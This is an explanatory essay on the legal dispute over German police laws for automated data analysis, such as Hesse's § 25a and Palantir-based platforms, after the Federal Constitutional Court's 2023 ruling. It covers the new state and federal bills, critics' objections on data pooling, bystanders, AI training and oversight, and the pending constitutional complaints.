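Much of the case was inadmissible because the complainants had not explained in enough detail why other state laws did not already contain the safeguards they wanted.

The second alternative remained in force, but the Court did not declare it constitutional. This alternative set no more limits on data and methods than the first, and the Court left open whether a strict threshold can make up for missing limits. The Court also did not decide whether the interests and crimes named in the two laws were important enough. The data protection commissioners doubted this for parts of the catalogue.

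The adequacy of oversight also remained unresolved. Hesse had argued that its data protection commissioner could order remedies and that the general duties to inform people applied. But the commissioner said he could not order even a temporary restriction on the processing, and that people's right of access covered the source databases but not the results of an analysis. The police had consulted his office about their general orders only in 2019.

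The lack of labelling gave good reason to doubt that police complied with purpose limitation. The Court did not rule on whether they complied, and used this evidence only to assess how severe an interference the laws allowed.

The subject has since returned to the Court in a complaint about Hesse's reformed law (1 BvR 1557/24). In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, their statement for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) again discuss open-ended methods and the difficulty of auditing the software.

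## The dispute over the laws passed since 2023

After the ruling, Hesse and Hamburg rewrote their provisions, and other states and the federal government began drafting their own powers. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, calls this a wave of legislation and sees a familiar pattern behind it. In nearly three dozen earlier decisions on how security authorities handle information, the Court had also accepted an instrument in principle and told legislatures to improve the safeguards.

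### The case for the new laws

Supporters can point to the ruling, because the Court allowed automated analysis and explained how a statute can limit it. The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2025) accepted this point while criticising the state's draft. It added that a legislature has some discretion in judging the facts and the effects of its laws, and that others can review these judgments only in part.

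The police want legislatures to use that discretion. On 21 September 2026, eight experts spoke to the interior committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, about bills for the federal police forces. According to Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026), Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), called the planned powers up to date and praised their "technology-neutral wording". Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP said that authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions. Both were speaking about a package that also includes searching the internet for faces. The explanatory memorandum to one of the bills, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, calls automated data analysis "a central building block".

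Police also argue that they could hardly do without the software. In 2025, the chief digital officer of Hesse's police warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir's help. Kurz and colleagues quote the remark in their statement for the Chaos Computer Club, dated 27 March 2026. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) mentions murder and child abuse among the crimes the software can help solve. Kurz and colleagues reply that, as far as the public knows, nobody has evaluated the Hessian system scientifically, and that anecdotes about hits are no substitute. The evidence that the software is useful has hardly improved since the 2022 hearing.

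### Hesse's new § 25a

Hesse rewrote § 25a in 2023 and changed it again in December 2024. Kurz and colleagues describe its main rules:

- Police may combine case management data, case files, data from police information systems, telephone traffic data, other telecommunications data, data from seized items and data from exchanges between police forces.
- They may not include data from bugged homes or remote computer searches, and they may not connect the system directly to internet services.
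- Many officers may have access to a smaller part of the data, and a few officers to a larger part.
- The weightier the reason for an analysis, the more complex the analysis may be.
- Police must ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use.

These rules respond to several of the Court's objections to the old provision, which limited neither the data nor the methods.

But naming types of data does little to limit what police can analyse if the list covers most of what they hold, as Kurz and colleagues say it does. They find no cap on quantity, and a storage period only for telephone traffic data, which is "regularly two years". For such data, the Court required both a limit on quantity and a fixed maximum storage period, and a period that applies only as a rule may not be a fixed maximum. Despite the ban on a direct internet connection, officers may still import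 stored material from the internet, including bulk exports from social networks.

The rules on access and complexity follow the Court's scheme, in which police may act on weaker grounds if they use less data and simpler methods. Police trying to prevent a bombing may therefore run a more complex analysis than police dealing with a series of burglaries, but the principle alone does not determine how many steps the software may take in either case. Kurz and colleagues argue that two programs could both comply with § 25a and still work in fundamentally different ways.

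Bergemann and Kinz make a similar complaint about the new laws in general. They find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the Court's guidance on how to control the severity of the interference with rights, above all through the choice of which databases to include.

### Other states and the federal bills

North Rhine-Westphalia amended its police law extensively in late 2025. Its police may still use Gotham, which they call DAR, according to the GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. In Bavaria, Article 61a of the Police Tasks Act gives police the power to analyse data automatically, and their Gotham platform is called VeRA. The GFF says Bavarian police used VeRA for at least a year without a legal basis. In its complaint against Article 61a, the GFF (2025) argues that the law hardly restricts the type and amount of data.

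More states have drafted similar powers. In a statement on Lower Saxony's bill, Pfeffer (2026) called the planned power extremely intrusive and assessed it against the 2023 ruling and European law.

An earlier federal security package failed in 2024 in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and the governing coalition then collapsed. The next government presented new plans in April 2026. They would allow the BKA and the Federal Police to use automated data analysis and would add a § 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure. The draft published by the Deutscher Bundestag gives this section the title "automated data analysis across proceedings". Baack reports in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026) that members of the Bundestag heavily criticised the bills at the first reading in July. The committee hearing followed in September.

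At that hearing, nearly all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the new powers. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who teaches future federal officials, said the rules on data analysis still needed "groundwork". He called data analysis probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had had to decide on in 25 years.

Section 98e is meant for solving crimes that have already happened. Criminal procedure requires a suspicion, whereas police law requires a danger, so the thresholds from 2023 do not carry over directly. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, considers the proposed thresholds too low and objects that police would not need a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises the bills for the BKA and the Federal Police because they do nothing to stop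 officers from searching entire databases and beyond for a single relevant item. She also argues that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies unanswered.

### Merging the databases

While much of this criticism concerns what happens once an officer starts an analysis, Botta objects to how the data is stored beforehand. Police could link databases for a single search when a case requires it, but the new laws let them keep the merged data permanently. Botta argues that both the existing and the planned laws set no conditions or time limits for storing data in the pool, and considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. The claim about time limits is slightly too broad for Hesse, given its rule on telephone traffic data, but it holds for the other types of data on Hesse's list.

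The 2023 judgment can be cited against Botta, because the Court gave less weight to brief comparisons that have no consequences for people whose data produce no match. On this view, including an accident witness's record in the pool is a minor interference as long as the record never appears in an officer's results, especially since the police already hold it lawfully in another database. The Court also knew that hessenDATA was a permanent platform, yet it set no general conditions for pooling the data.

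Kurz and colleagues describe the software in a way that makes this comparison less convincing. They say that it builds a new database and re-evaluates it internally whenever the system changes, without an officer requesting a search. Linking and weighting the records also creates new data about the people in them. If they are right, the processing does not end after a few seconds, and the pool contains more than copies of records the police already had.

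Botta's position is therefore stronger for permanent platforms like Hesse's than for software that links databases briefly and then separates them. The Court's 2024 conditions for storing data as a precaution also support his position. Much depends on whether the Court regards the pool as a new store of personal data or only as technical preparation for a search.

### Bystanders in the data

In June 2025, the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported on how Hesse had adapted hessenDATA to the ruling. According to Kurz and colleagues' account of the report, the police restricted what the roughly 2,000 officers with access could see, without reducing the amount of data in the system. The software reportedly now hides certain hits from these officers but still processes the underlying records.

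Supporters can defend this solution with the Court's own reasoning. If an officer never sees a witness's name, the analysis is unlikely to lead the police to question or watch her. Narrower access also reduces the risk of misuse, and the Court treated the number of users as relevant to how severely the analysis interferes with people's rights.

However, hiding a name does not necessarily remove a person from the analysis. Suppose a woman who once reported a traffic accident has exchanged calls with two burglary suspects who do not know each other. If the software uses her record to connect the two men and hides only her name, it has still used her data to produce a lead, and officers may soon ask who connects them. She would be protected if the software left her record out when calculating connections. The reported distinction between visibility and processing suggests that her record stays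 in, but it does not establish whether hidden records influence the results officers see.

In its 2024 complaint against the Hessian law, GFF argues that the law does too little to exclude the data of uninvolved people. GFF discusses case management data, telephone traffic data and other databases separately. It also objects that the law does not restrict where the data come from. For example, according to Kurz and colleagues, data that the intelligence services or the federal migration office pass to the police can enter the system through the police information exchange.

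Hesse's amended law on help for people with mental illness requires hospitals to tell the police when they are about to discharge certain patients whom they had held because they posed a danger to others, and to pass on the information needed to assess the risk. Kurz and colleagues say that the police analysis also uses these data, and they want the legislature to exclude all health data. A match could affect how police treat a patient for years, even if the patient has committed no crime.

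NDR and WDR also reported that police in Hesse use the system about 15,000 times a year, or some 60 times per working day. That is slightly more than the ministry reported before the ruling, so the ruling does not seem to have reduced the system's use. Kurz and colleagues infer that the software has become part of everyday police work and is no longer limited to the serious situations that § 25a covers. The figure fits this conclusion but cannot prove it, because it does not show on what grounds officers ran the analyses.

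### AI under the new thresholds

On 13 December 2024, Hesse lifted restrictions on AI in § 25a. The drafters said they wanted to use AI to extend the possible uses of hessenDATA. Kurz and colleagues conclude that the law now permits systems that learn from large amounts of unstructured police data and create new links themselves.

Section 25a covers both dangers and precautionary action against serious crime. Allowing self-learning AI contradicts the ruling wherever the precautionary power applies without an identifiable danger. Where the law does require such a danger, the dispute is about whether the safeguards are good enough.

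On safeguards, Hesse's drafters answer that the system is supposed to deliver reliable findings of fact and that police may use only methods largely free of errors and discrimination. Kurz and colleagues think today's language models cannot meet this standard, because the models make too many mistakes and nobody can reliably reproduce or retrace their results. They also doubt that the ban on discriminatory algorithms will work. Police check members of minorities especially often, so these people appear more often in police data, and software that learns from the data can reinforce the imbalance.

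A rule that demands reliable results does little to restrict the police unless someone tests the software against a maximum error rate or an independent body measures how often it makes mistakes.

The federal bills would also let the BKA and the Federal Police develop and train IT systems with large amounts of police data, some of it highly sensitive. GFF (2026) considers the conditions for this far too weak. Kurz and colleagues make the same objection in Hesse, where they find no rules on anonymising training data or limiting its age. They argue that once a model has been trained on someone's data, developers cannot fully remove that data, so the person's rights to correction and deletion lose much of their value. Botta's statement on Berlin's police bill, *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, examines whether training and testing count as a change of purpose under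 the EU directive on police data, which would need its own justification.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules, which are stricter for AI systems that pose greater risks. Pfeffer says that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must meet special requirements for accuracy, robustness and IT security, including when they substantially change a system. In Hesse it is unclear who must meet these requirements, because Palantir supplies the software but the police run a modified version and may themselves count as the provider. The high-risk classification does not prohibit the tools, and complying with the Act would not replace the threshold that the German constitution requires.

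### Statute, police rules and software updates

Legislatures have a reasonable argument for leaving details open. Software changes faster than statutes, and the Court itself allowed parliaments to leave technical matters to the administration. Link praises technology-neutral wording out of the same practical concern.

The critics reply that the new laws leave more than details undecided. GFF says Hesse's legislature left essential rules to the police. LfDI Baden-Württemberg also questioned whether the legislature in its own state, under the draft law there, was itself deciding enough about the interferences with fundamental rights.

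According to Kurz and colleagues, many of the important choices in Hesse are made in the software's configuration. It determines which records the program links, how much weight each receives and how strong a connection must be before it counts as a hit. An update can change any of these settings. As under the old law, the police leadership may order "essential changes" after hearing the data protection commissioner. But a few lines of code can change how a system works, and it is unclear who decides whether an update is an essential change, and by what criteria.

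Supervisors would struggle to check such changes even if the police reported all of them. Palantir treats how its software works as a trade secret and sends its own staff to maintain it. The law requires police to log access to the system but not the processing inside it. An auditor could therefore see which officer opened the platform, but not necessarily whose data the software had combined to produce a result. Kurz and colleagues want logs of the processing itself and a record of the version and configuration in use at any time.

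The only known outside inspection of the software in Germany took place in 2023, when the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, a research institute for IT security, examined the version Bavaria had bought. According to Kurz and colleagues, the review cost 430,000 euros and covered the system only at one point in time. It did not estimate how often the software produces false hits, and the report is not public. The review therefore cannot show whether the current versions in Bavaria or Hesse meet legal limits, but it does show that a police force can have experts examine the software before using it.

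The need for flexibility does not explain why a law would leave the functions unspecified, because the limits on method that the Court described, such as a cap on the number of automatic steps, would still apply if the police switched products. Those limits would also give supervisors something definite to check.

Kurz and colleagues go further than the Court by calling for mandatory open-source software that the police control themselves. They argue that proprietary formats make it hard to leave a supplier and that a European company could create similar dependence. ntv reports that Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027. A new supplier might ease worries about an American company, but § 25a would allow the new software to use the same range of methods.

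### The new constitutional complaints

The Court has not yet ruled on whether any of the new laws complies. Before the 2023 judgment, GFF (2022) filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's power, objecting among other things to weak oversight, inadequate rights to information and missing rules on data quality. The Court declined to hear it in February 2026, a few months after the state amended its law. The complaint challenged the old text, so the refusal is little evidence of whether the amended law is constitutional.

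Two other complaints were still pending in mid-2026, and in September Bäuerle still described two of the new laws as under challenge. The GFF filed the complaint against Hesse's new law in June 2024, and the Court has since served it on the other parties. The GFF filed the complaint against Bavaria's Article 61a in July 2025, with the support of the Chaos Computer Club.
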